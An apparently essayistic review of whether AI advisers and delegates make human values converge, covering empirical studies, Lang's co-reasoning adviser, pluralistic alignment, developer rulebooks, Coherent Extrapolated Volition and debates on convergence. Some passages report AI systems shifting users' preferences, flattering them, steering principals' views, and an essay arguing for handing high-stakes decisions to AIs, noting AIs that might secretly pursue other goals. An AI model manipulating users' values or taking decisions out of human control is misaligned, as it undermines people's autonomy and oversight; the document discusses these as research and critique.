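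*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, whose similarity is about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they would be fairly similar whoever wrote them. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

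Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, pairing responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. An effect remains, but it is considerably smaller than the original comparison suggested.

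They also dispute the original claim that metaphors about time fall into two clusters, rivers and weavers. Of the responses from 43 of the original models, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. So the models mostly agree on one metaphor, but it goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might agree on it too. Neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

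*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, up to eight times each, and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers that US undergraduates gave in around 2004. The most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of model answers and 36% of human ones, and model answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. The tasks differed, since the students listed as many examples as they could, but the difference in concentration is large.

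Parikh concludes that a person who consults three assistants is drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution. That fairly describes how the assistants name trees, but it doesn't show that they would give the same advice about Ruth's parents. Two people who both think of oak can disagree about nearly everything else. Honesty was the most common virtue named in the census, but it made up only 23% of answers, one of the lowest shares for a top answer in any category.

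Models can also have similar values without using similar wording. Rios-Sialer (2026) points out in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that a model can vary its vocabulary while conveying essentially the same meaning. Three delegates could write Ruth quite different letters that all recommend taking the job. A test of shared values would have to give many companies' models the same dilemmas, vary the phrasing, and compare their choices with people's. Parikh cites a Center for AI Safety dashboard on which models rank outcomes almost identically when forced to choose. Otherwise, the direct evidence here for shared values comes mostly from a few models or a narrow range of questions, and the evidence for shared wording is much stronger.

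### Where the similarity comes from

If models resemble one another because companies train them on much the same text, competition between companies may not make them differ. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed models through successive stages of training. A base model first learns to continue text from a very large collection. Developers then train it on example conversations (instruction tuning) and later adjust it using preferences and rewards. Responses were already very similar after instruction tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more so.

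Fortier and colleagues then tested whether instruction tuning creates this similarity or brings it out of the base model. They trained a small Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including metaphors on other topics, and it still developed favorite metaphors for most of the topics they tested. When they added one example that used an existing favorite, the model used that favorite in 48% to 92% of its answers. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river. They conclude that instruction tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but does not introduce it.

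Parikh's results are partly consistent with this. From a short list of the most common answers in each category, base models already ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But training can also make a new answer common. When asked to pick any word, the base version of one model gave "serendipity" in none of 199 answers. After instruction tuning, "serendipity" was its most frequent answer, at 14%.

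These experiments concern metaphors and single words, and values may behave differently. Developers train models to handle ethical questions, usually with far more than one example. In Fortier and colleagues' tests, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to learn it. A company could therefore probably give its model distinctive values, at least on questions it included in training. On other questions, the model might still resemble everyone else's.

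### MacAskill's argument and the reply that users can choose

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, argues that the character of widely used AI could shape society even if companies' models differ. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he points out that millions of people already ask AI systems for personal, political and ethical advice. He expects them to hand over more decisions as their trust grows over the years. Many have no strong views on a given matter and are happy to accept guidance. A handful of companies decide how the systems use this discretion, and only a few people at each company are mainly responsible. Wiblin adds that people who spend much of their time with models may pick up some of the models' behavior.

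MacAskill describes a range from an AI that only obeys to one that pursues only its own goals, and he favors something in between. This AI would have broad, uncontroversial prosocial drives and would help people reflect, but he thinks it would be a mistake for it to tell users that a particular moral theory is true. He suggests that an AI could sometimes nudge people in ways they would consider better if they reflected. According to the second view, the danger lies in this nudging, because the AI has to estimate what people would think on reflection, and its estimate may include its own default values.

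One reply is that users can switch to a different model. Wiblin says he stopped using Google's Gemini because its flattery troubled him, and he expects many people would avoid a model with philosophical commitments they disliked. Such choices could preserve a good deal of disagreement. In the example with two companies, if the people at 2 and 4 chose the delegate with a default of 3, and the people at 6 and 8 chose the one with a default of 7, the variance of the estimates would fall only from 5 to 4.25. But the two people in each pair would still become more alike, and the companies' defaults would have to differ.

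Users would also have to notice the default. Wiblin could easily notice Gemini's flattery, which MacAskill says typically fills the first paragraph of its replies. Ruth would find it much harder to notice that her delegate had used the model's value judgment to settle a question about strangers. Companies can also withdraw a model that people have chosen, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5 and users lost access to GPT-4o overnight.

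Users' instructions also have some effect. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors using several different phrasings. The most effective phrasings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44% of the answers were durian. Many users who ask a model to depart from its default can therefore get the same alternative.

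A user could do more by instructing the delegate to act as a mirror rather than a trustee. In a simulation by Fulay and colleagues, mirrors preserved most of the disagreement between the parties. They also argue that an AI system should tell users when it acts as a trustee. But a mirror wouldn't provide much of the help with reflection that Ruth wanted from her delegate, and it would still have to guess about anything her record doesn't cover. She can tell it to give her parents more weight because she already knows that their weight matters to her. She is less likely to give it instructions about strangers, so the delegate would have to ask her about them or leave the question open to keep its default out of her values.

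## The view that well-built delegates would keep people different

People who hold the third view think a population with well-built delegates would stay at least as varied as one without them, because they expect each delegate to work from its own user's answers. For example, Ruth's delegate could ask her about strangers and work from her answer, while her neighbor's delegate did the same with a quite different answer.

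The comparison with a population without delegates matters because people already influence one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that social pressure moves each of the four people with the job offer a tenth of the way toward the group's average every year. After five years, the variance falls from 5 to about 1.7. If delegates help everyone resist half of that pressure, it falls only to about 3. Values still converge, but less than they would have without delegates, and a researcher who compared only the first year with the fifth might conclude that the delegates caused the convergence.

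A delegate could help someone resist social pressure by reminding them of their own reasons. For example, a man who wants to leave a well-paid career to look after his brother may hear from everyone he knows that he is throwing his life away. His delegate can remind him why he decided to do it, find others who made the same choice, and bring up arguments that his community never offers.

New arguments may increase variety within each community while reducing it across the whole population. Suppose two people in one village both give family ties a weight of 2, and two people in another village both give them a weight of 8. Neighbors agree, and the overall variance is 9. If arguments from the other village then move one person in each village to 5, neighbors disagree in both villages, but the overall variance falls to 4.5.

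Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, gives three reasons to prefer an adviser that starts from its user's own values to one that promotes a fixed doctrine, such as utilitarianism. First, people have little reason to choose a doctrinal adviser unless they already half accept its doctrine. Second, general principles help little with what the philosopher Chang calls hard choices, where the options are on a par and the person has to decide which one to commit to. Lang's examples include end-of-life care for a parent and the choice of a career. Third, a doctrinal adviser keeps promoting the same doctrine, whereas a personal one can change with its user. These reasons favor personal advisers over doctrinal ones, but they don't show whether people with a personal adviser would stay more varied than people with none.

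### The Anchoring Problem

Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are now and one of their aspirational self, the person they wish to be. The adviser answers each question in the way it predicts will bring the user closer to that aspirational self. If a host offers a traveler a meat dish, for instance, her adviser might remind her that she has wanted to be a vegetarian for years.

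Suppose she replies that this isn't who she wants to be. She may never have wanted to be that person, in which case the adviser's model of her was wrong. She may have changed her mind. Or she may still want it and be making excuses because the food smells good. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia.

Lang calls the adviser's difficulty the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever the user now aspires to, but then it accepts every excuse as a change of heart. Or it can "drop anchor" by holding to the values she started with, in which case it dismisses her as making excuses even when her values have really changed.

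Defenders of variety won't get what they want from a delegate that always follows its principal's current views, or from one that always holds to her earlier views. The first kind cannot protect an unusual outlook, because its record will change as she gives in to her neighbors. To protect her outlook, a delegate has to treat some of her changes of mind as the result of pressure. But a delegate that always holds to her earlier views will also preserve differences that she has good reason to give up.

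To tell these cases apart, Lang borrows a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. Someone with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but loving hiking doesn't conflict with loving Beethoven. The aspiring vegetarian's conflict is deeper because, by her principles, the taste of meat shouldn't count at all. Lang thinks akrasia occurs only in this deeper kind of conflict, where he would have the adviser support the outlook that the user endorses on reflection, but only by default. Huckleberry Finn believes he is doing wrong when he lies to protect Jim, who has escaped from slavery, so an adviser that backed Huck's considered judgment would have told him to turn Jim in.

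### Co-reasoning and the choice of what to discuss

Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user settle such disagreements by giving each other reasons. The adviser contributes its memory of what the user has said and done, while the user contributes introspection and knowledge of their life that the adviser lacks. In one example, a man who has tried to live as a utilitarian says the theory demands too much. The adviser asks whether he ever believed it, what he felt when it suggested giving away his spare wealth, and whether he has previously met demands that at first seemed too great. It considers revising its models only after asking these questions. It expects more justification when a change is abrupt, important and poorly explained. It cannot forbid him anything, but it does not accept the change until he has given reasons to support it.

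Co-reasoning would protect Ruth from an adviser that announced what she really wants. It would protect her much less from one that chooses which of her inconsistencies to discuss. Suppose she calls herself devoted to her family but missed her father's last two birthdays, and calls herself ambitious but let two promotions pass. The adviser could fairly raise either, but discussing the birthdays could lead her to conclude that she cares less about her family than she says, while discussing the promotions could lead her to the same conclusion about her career. She would participate fully and give her own reasons in both conversations.

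The demand for justification can also favor one side. Suppose 100 people come to care more about family and another 100 come to care more about their careers, all for equally good reasons. The adviser finds the shift toward family surprising, so it challenges everyone who makes it, but it challenges only 20 of the people who shift toward career. If a quarter of those it challenges abandon the change, 75 people still care more about family and 95 still care more about their careers. The result is directional drift, even though every question the adviser asked was reasonable.

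Lang comes close to this objection himself. He doubts that a "Socratic" AI, which has no doctrine and only helps people reason, could be free of values, because something has to determine which questions it asks. The same is true of a co-reasoning adviser. He also argues that users cannot customize the adviser's theory of how values change, because the adviser needs that theory to judge whether a revision is genuine. All delegates from one developer might therefore apply the same standard for a genuine change of mind, and supporters of the second view worry about model defaults of this kind.

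He acknowledges that an adviser might influence its user's values too much, especially if the user is isolated or regards it as an authority. He replies that no way of presenting information is neutral and that advertisers and friends already influence people. An adviser could also keep its influence low by default, and many separate assistants would probably be less dangerous than one central system. This last point is weaker if all the assistants run on the same model.

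A developer could show Ruth every discrepancy and let her choose, or have the delegate pick one at random. Either way, the delegate would still decide what counts as a discrepancy.

### A study of people who helped design their own agents

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) examined what happens when people help shape an agent that represents them. Twelve UK residents answered a survey about their values, personality and homes, and GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description for an agent to use. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, responded to three scenarios about household energy, and compared their responses with their agent's. Where the two sets of responses differed significantly, the participant's comments were added to the description and the agent responded again. Later, participants and agents responded separately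 to a new set of scenarios.

Ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. But the agents' responses were more alike than the people's. In the interviews, every agent initially supported a social tariff, which is cheaper energy for households that struggle with bills, while some participants opposed it. In a later scenario that required a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. Some participants were neutral on some questions, but no agent was. One scenario proposed slowing electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides, the agent was in favor.

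Agents matched their principals best on questions where people agreed, so the personal descriptions helped least on questions where people disagreed, even though those were the questions that most required them. No participant could have noticed this, because each saw only one agent.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". He suggests that participants trusted their agents partly because the interviews usually ended with a successful correction. He also suggests that people like things they helped to make and readily believe that general statements describe them personally. Some participants preferred their agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. One man who had opposed automated control of his appliances decided, after reading his agent's answer, that he really objected to control by outsiders. He may have understood himself better, or the agent may have steered him,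 and the study cannot distinguish the two.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that participation increased trust. It used one model and a topic on which few people have settled views, and Fell warns against reading its counts as effect sizes. Even so, its results pose a problem for the third view, because the agents were more alike than the people they represented, even though each agent had a personal description that its principal had corrected.

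### Comparing people with who they would have been

Carroll's partial remedy for steering is to judge a system by the values a person would have had without it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this idea with simulated users. They first trained a model on records of users' choices to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They then judged the items that users chose by three sets of preferences. These were the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random. To discourage manipulation, they trained a recommender to maximize the sum:

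score = value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by natural preferences

A recommender that changes people until they like what it offers scores well on the first term but poorly on the other two. The table shows average totals from 1,000 simulated runs in which the researchers knew how users' preferences changed.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
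|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes the next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimizes long-term value on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender pushed users into one region of preferences, where their choices were less random and it could satisfy them more reliably. The recommender that looked only one step ahead had a similar but much weaker effect. Training on all three terms largely prevented the shift, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the long-term recommender. This training also helped when the researchers used their learned model of users instead of the true dynamics. However, they had designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and nobody can observe real people's preferences so directly.

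A delegate would need a different baseline, perhaps a person's values after discussing randomly chosen questions. But measured against any such baseline, some of the benefits that the third view promises would look like interference. If the man with the sick brother hears a good argument that none of his neighbors would have offered, his values will move away from where they would otherwise have gone. If he would have given in to his neighbors, a delegate that helps him hold out will also seem to be interfering. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize some harmless systems, and they treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate. The comparison with initial preferences has a simpler problem, which is that it would reward anchoring if used alone.

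### Asking people which changes they would accept

People also have opinions about how their own values should change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as a wish to be rid of one's own sexist instincts. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form. Someone might be willing to become religious through years of study but not through subliminal messages. Ammann's test of legitimacy also concerns the process, but it applies one standard to everyone, while following preference-change preferences would let people set their own.

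Well-built delegates could protect variety in how people reflect as well as in what they conclude. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual conditions for idealization, such as full information and calm reasoning, are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people may believe their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. If every delegate assumed that people should reflect calmly, delegates would impose one kind of idealization on people who might reject it. Ruth's delegate could instead ask her whether she would learn more about what she wants from two weeks in the new city or from a month of thinking alone.

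Her answer might depend on how the delegate phrased the question, and Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that phrasing can affect stated preferences. The delegate could also change her preferences about change, so after a year of guidance she might accept influence she would have refused at the start. Recording her answers before the guidance began would guard against this, but that record would then become an anchor. She might also wish only mildly to care less about her parents' approval, yet be very strongly attached to it. Franklin and colleagues think that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but they give no rule for weighing them. They call for research but did not survey anyone, so their article does not show how much people differ in the changes they would accept.

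### Three kinds of pluralism

Other proposals concern the underlying model. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways in which a model could represent different values:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.)
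- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as a religion or a moral theory.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population would.

The first kind would give Ruth arguments she has never heard. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and if the range is too wide, the model may present weak positions as more credible than they are. Ruth might also prefer a recommendation to a survey of opinion.

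Steerable pluralism is the kind closest to what a personal delegate would do. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists several techniques for adapting a model to one user or group from a small amount of information. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering by broad categories can reduce people to stereotypes. A delegate that knew only Ruth's age, religion and town would give her the typical outlook of people who share them.

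It is also hard to check whether steering has worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models that make decisions for organizations. In one area of work, the models' final decisions were about equally accurate, even though the models differed greatly in how well they followed an organization's way of deciding. Ruth's delegate might likewise make the choices she would have made while applying values she doesn't hold. She would discover this only when a new situation led it to a choice she would not have made.

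Distributional pluralism can preserve a population's variety while failing the individuals in it. Suppose 80 people in 100 would put family first and 20 would put career first. A model advises each person at random, recommending family 80% of the time and career 20% of the time, and everyone follows its advice. Sixteen people then switch from family to career, and 16 switch the other way. The population still divides 80 to 20, but almost a third of its members have changed their priorities.

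A developer would also have to choose the reference population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality partly shapes the existing distribution of opinions, so a model that copies it may also copy biases and exclusions. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that standard alignment training may make models less distributionally pluralistic, so a developer who wanted distributional pluralism would probably have to train for it.

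### Several delegates, or time without one

Ruth could consult several delegates from different companies, but whether this would preserve variety depends on how she combined their forecasts. In the earlier example of delegates with noisy evidence, a single delegate per person reduced the variance from 1 to 0.625 in one round. If each person had two delegates that made independent errors and pooled their evidence before forecasting, the variance would fall only to 0.75, because a forecaster with better evidence relies less on the population average. If people instead averaged two separate forecasts, the variance would fall to about 0.59. Each forecast would already lean toward the population average, and averaging them would cancel some of the random error that had kept people apart.

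The delegates' errors would also have to be independent. Delegates that use similar models or read the same record would tend to make the same mistakes. Parikh's census suggests that different companies' models often give the same answers, at least to simple questions. Ruth would also have to share six years of private conversations with more companies and decide for herself which delegate to believe when they disagreed.

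Alternatively, Ruth could spend some weeks thinking without a delegate, so that ordinary life could restore differences that guidance had reduced. A developer who scheduled such breaks at random could also roughly estimate the delegates' influence by comparing people who were on a break with people who weren't. The estimate would probably be too low, because people on a break would still be thinking about many of their delegates' questions.

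Ruth's family, her friends and advertisers would still influence her during time without a delegate. The man with the sick brother would lose his delegate's support just when his neighbors were pressing him to change his mind. Lang suggests a less strict arrangement in reply to the worry that personal advisers will keep people from considering other opinions. He expects many advisers would send their users to seek experiences and other people's views outside the chat, as they might for a father who wanted to be more attentive to his children. But the delegate would still choose when to send Ruth out and might suggest where to go.

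### What developers' written rules cover

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking. Anthropic reasons that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and it lists "a homogenization of views" among the outcomes it wants to avoid. Claude may still share its opinions and say when a claim is false. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, describes the document as a crucial part of training but admits that Claude may not always live up to it.

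The constitution rules out using selective emphasis to create a false impression. But if a delegate asked Ruth many questions about ambition and none about her parents, she might not come to believe anything false. The broader instruction to protect her independent reasoning could still cover this case, but the model would have to detect the problem during the conversation, even though each question looked fair.

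OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior. In announcing an earlier version, OpenAI emphasized control by users and developers, who could override most of the guidelines within limits the company set. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists among those limits a rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. Such a rule applies most clearly to people who want to use a model to influence others, and would hardly apply to a delegate whose ordinary questions changed its principal's views about family.

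Overriding guidelines could help Ruth keep her delegate close to her own outlook, if she knew which ones to change. But a company that built delegates on OpenAI's models could also change the guidelines before Ruth used her delegate. Anthropic emphasizes the model's own restraint, so Ruth would have to do less, but the result would depend more on whether training had worked.

Anthropic has separate rules for customers who use Claude to influence other people. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* describes a revised policy, effective November 12, 2026. The policy prohibits fake accounts, fabricated news sites and hidden sources in influence campaigns. It also ends a blanket ban on personalized voter targeting but still forbids deceptive targeting.

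### Differences that flattery protects

A delegate could also keep people different by telling each of them that they are right. The Integrity Institute, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, argues that language models tend to affirm users, repeat their beliefs back to them and avoid the friction of a human conversation, so people who talk with them at length can find their views constantly validated. This is commentary rather than a controlled study, but it fits the experiment by Williams and colleagues in which a model learned to agree with each simulated user's politics.

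In Lang's terms, a flattering delegate always chases the horizon. Suppose the person who puts the weight of family at 2 does so because he assumes his sister will look after their parents, when she is about to move abroad. A friend would probably mention it, but a delegate that had learned to please him might praise his independence instead, and he would stay at 2. The spread of values across the population would look healthy, but part of it would rest on uncorrected mistakes.

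Co-reasoning is supposed to prevent this by making users justify themselves. Many people would find that tiresome, though, and a company that trained its delegates on user approval would have a reason to make them stop asking for justifications. Anthropic tells Claude to engage critically instead of offering "empty validation", which should help if training succeeds. But a delegate that challenges its user has to decide which beliefs to challenge. If millions of delegates decide the same way, they may make people's values more alike even while correcting their mistakes.

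## The view that convergence through reflection would be progress

The man who gives family ties a weight of 2 does so because he mistakenly expects his sister to look after their parents. If his delegate tells him that she is moving abroad and he raises the weight to 4, the four people's weights become 4, 4, 6 and 8, and the variance falls from 5 to 2.75. Their values are more alike, but it is hard to say what anyone has lost. People who hold the fourth view expect much of the convergence caused by good delegates to be like this. They think many disagreements come from ignorance, haste or bad reasoning, so people who reflect well should end up closer together, and a society that insisted on keeping its present range of values would also keep the mistakes behind it.

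But correcting mistakes can also move people apart. Suppose the person at 4 learned that a cousin had already agreed to care for his parents, and moved to 2. The variance would rise from 5 to 6.75. Anyone who holds the fourth view therefore needs a reason to expect that corrections will mostly bring people together. The reasons so far are philosophical arguments, since nobody has watched people reflect under anything like ideal conditions.

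### Acting where extrapolated wishes agree

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what goal people should give to an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want after changes of this kind. The AI would do this for everyone, supposing that they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition includes social life in the extrapolation, so the AI would not be predicting what each person would conclude alone.

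The AI would then act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Yudkowsky names three things that weaken a prediction about someone's volition: spread, muddle and distance. Ruth's volition would have a lot of spread if nobody could predict whether she would take the job. It would be muddled if she would regret going and staying equally. Distance is how hard it would be to explain her extrapolated wish to her as she is now. At a short distance she would agree as soon as she heard it, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she could make no sense of it.

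Coherence is not a majority vote. A mild, muddled preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference among 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can follow, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop, visibly and safely, instead of guessing. (Two days later he decided that the rules about coherence and influence did not belong in the AI's starting design, because they might make that design too hard to replace.)

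He gives several reasons to expect some coherence. People disagree partly because they guess differently about facts, think problems through badly, and have impulses they would like to be rid of. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, since two feuding peoples want opposite things, while the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. But he allows that humanity may turn out to want nothing in particular, and he would not let the programmers force an agreement that wasn't there.

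People could also agree on something bad. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of people care about fairness, even after extrapolation, and the other 80% vote to exclude them. He sees no way to rule this out in advance without the programmers imposing their own morality on everyone. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off but could not change the outcome.

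Yudkowsky guessed that people would be harmed if this AI argued with them, or even showed them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies rather than ask their extrapolated selves for the answers. A delegate like Ruth's, which guides her reflection, does roughly what he warned against. He also said that people who claim to act on a friend's volition should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. A delegate that followed this rule could tell Ruth about a mistake in her salary forecast, but it couldn't accept the job for her on the grounds that a wiser Ruth would want it.

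### Letting AIs do the reflecting

Yudkowsky's AI predicts what people would conclude, but some writers would rather have AIs reflect on morality themselves. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* suggests that the skill of moral reflection may be simpler than human values, and so may be easier for developers to instill. The hope is that good reflection leads to roughly the same place from any starting point within a "basin", as water in a basin runs to the bottom. An AI would still need a reasonable starting point, and developers might leave out something that people value. The essay therefore favors paths that first make many people wiser and better at cooperating. Personal assistants could help with this, though the essay gives them the lowest priority because companies will build them anyway.

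*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes the bolder proposal that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided that they change their values in response to good moral arguments. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a utilitarian blogger who wrote the guest essay while visiting Forethought. He argues that AIs could be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and could decide faster when events move quickly. Before any handoff, he wants strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly pursuing other goals. They should also be good at philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company.

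The essay compares three futures. In the best, AIs discover moral truths and act on them. In the second, there are no such truths, and the AIs work out a compromise between the views that people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose half of people would then want the greatest total welfare, 30% would see no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% would count a new life as good only above some level of welfare. The AIs would act like a parliament with seats in those proportions, so the handoff doesn't depend on everyone agreeing. In the third, nobody guides events by any moral view. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise is worth less than a tenth of the best future, and the unguided future less than a tenth of the compromise, but he does not derive these figures.

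He rejects the milder arrangement in which people stay in charge and take advice from AIs, because he thinks people would ignore the advice. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and he expects people to respond the same way to surprising advice about wild animals or digital minds. If he is right, delegates that only advise would change people's lives less than proponents of the first view fear or proponents of the fourth hope, at least when the advice is unwelcome. Ruth might still follow advice about which city to choose, since she already half wants both.

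Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that a handoff would lock in the AIs' values by arguing that humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, so keeping power in human hands isn't clearly safer. He would choose AIs that want to keep reflecting, and if the handoff came early, he would add a legal procedure that let humans take back control. He also argues that values will drift a long way over time unless somebody locks them in. If so, a future with strange values is not a drawback specific to a handoff, and it is better for reflection to guide the drift than for the values that spread most easily to become dominant.

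The legal procedure for taking back control is the most useful part of this reply, but it depends on people still wanting to use it. If delegates had spent years teaching people to find the AIs' judgments reasonable, people could keep the right to take back control and see no reason to exercise it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests testing the AIs' philosophical ability by asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but this test has a related weakness. Philosophers can recognize a bad argument, but they disagree about population ethics. If they marked down conclusions they found absurd, the AIs that passed would tend to be those that already agreed with them.

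### Moorhouse and MacAskill's doubts

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it, even under favorable conditions and with superintelligent advice. Their standard is very demanding because they assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Two people who agreed on nearly everything could still each regard the other's ideal future as mostly wasted. A population's values could therefore become far more alike than they are today without converging in this sense.

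They are not very reassured by present agreement. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these help with almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfied preferences will start to want different things. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

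People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. A hypothetical calculation shows what it would take for reflection to bring people's values together instead. Suppose that each round of reflection moves the values of everyone in a large population by an independent random amount with a variance of 1. If the variance across the population starts at 5, it will reach 15 after ten rounds. If everyone also moves a tenth of the way toward a shared destination in each round, the variance settles at about 5.3, close to where it started. If they move halfway, it settles at about 1.3. The fourth view therefore requires a strong pull toward a shared destination, and what could supply that pull depends on what morality is.

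Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that superintelligent advisers would clear up many factual disputes and errors of logic. A person might run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. But people could still start with different values and choose different ways to reflect. Many might want only advice that takes their religion or politics for granted, as politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. Others might ignore the result. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that endless reflection would convince them to spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway.

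Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If it is true, good reasoners have something to converge on, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider convergence more likely in that case. But the facts might be very far from what people want. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people may choose not to learn the facts, like someone who avoids a lecture on giving to charity. If it doesn't, everyone could learn the facts without changing their behavior, like someone who agrees that they ought to give but never does.

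If anti-realism is true instead, there are no such facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on a person's own attitudes. In its simplest form, the better outcome is whichever one a person prefers, and people prefer different things. In a more sophisticated form, it is whichever one an idealized version of the person would prefer. People would then converge only if their idealized versions preferred the same outcomes. That might happen if one way of idealizing people were objectively correct, but anyone who doubts that there are objective moral truths has little reason to think there is such a way.

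Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that without one, too many settings remain open. Two people might both become utilitarians who want to maximize pleasure and still disagree about which experiences are best, or about what kinds of brain should have them. Reflection also has settings, such as how much weight to give intuition against simplicity, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far a person may end up from their present values. Ruth's record probably covers none of these, so people could agree because of a model's default rather than because of anything about morality or human nature.

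Even if people would converge under good conditions, Moorhouse and MacAskill list several ways in which they might never get there, which they call blockers:

- Humanity could become extinct.
- Competition and selection could determine the future without anyone having chosen it.
- False beliefs about matters other than morality could spread better than true ones. Some ideas might be so gripping that most people who considered them would adopt them and never give them up.
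- An early decision could put the best futures out of reach before people had finished reflecting.

A population of delegates could make the third of these more likely, because an idea that worked on one principal would immediately be available to every delegate running on the same model.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a good future is more likely to come from trade than from general agreement. A small minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, might reach the correct moral view and bargain with everyone else. If most people cared mainly about our own galaxy, for example, they could keep it and leave other galaxies to people with more ambitious aims. They warn that threats could ruin such bargains, and that a concentration of power would make it less likely that anyone involved in the bargaining held the correct view. Delegates could do similar damage if they drew everyone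 toward the majority's values before people had reflected for long, because the minority that was right might disappear before it had anything to trade.

### One person with several idealized selves

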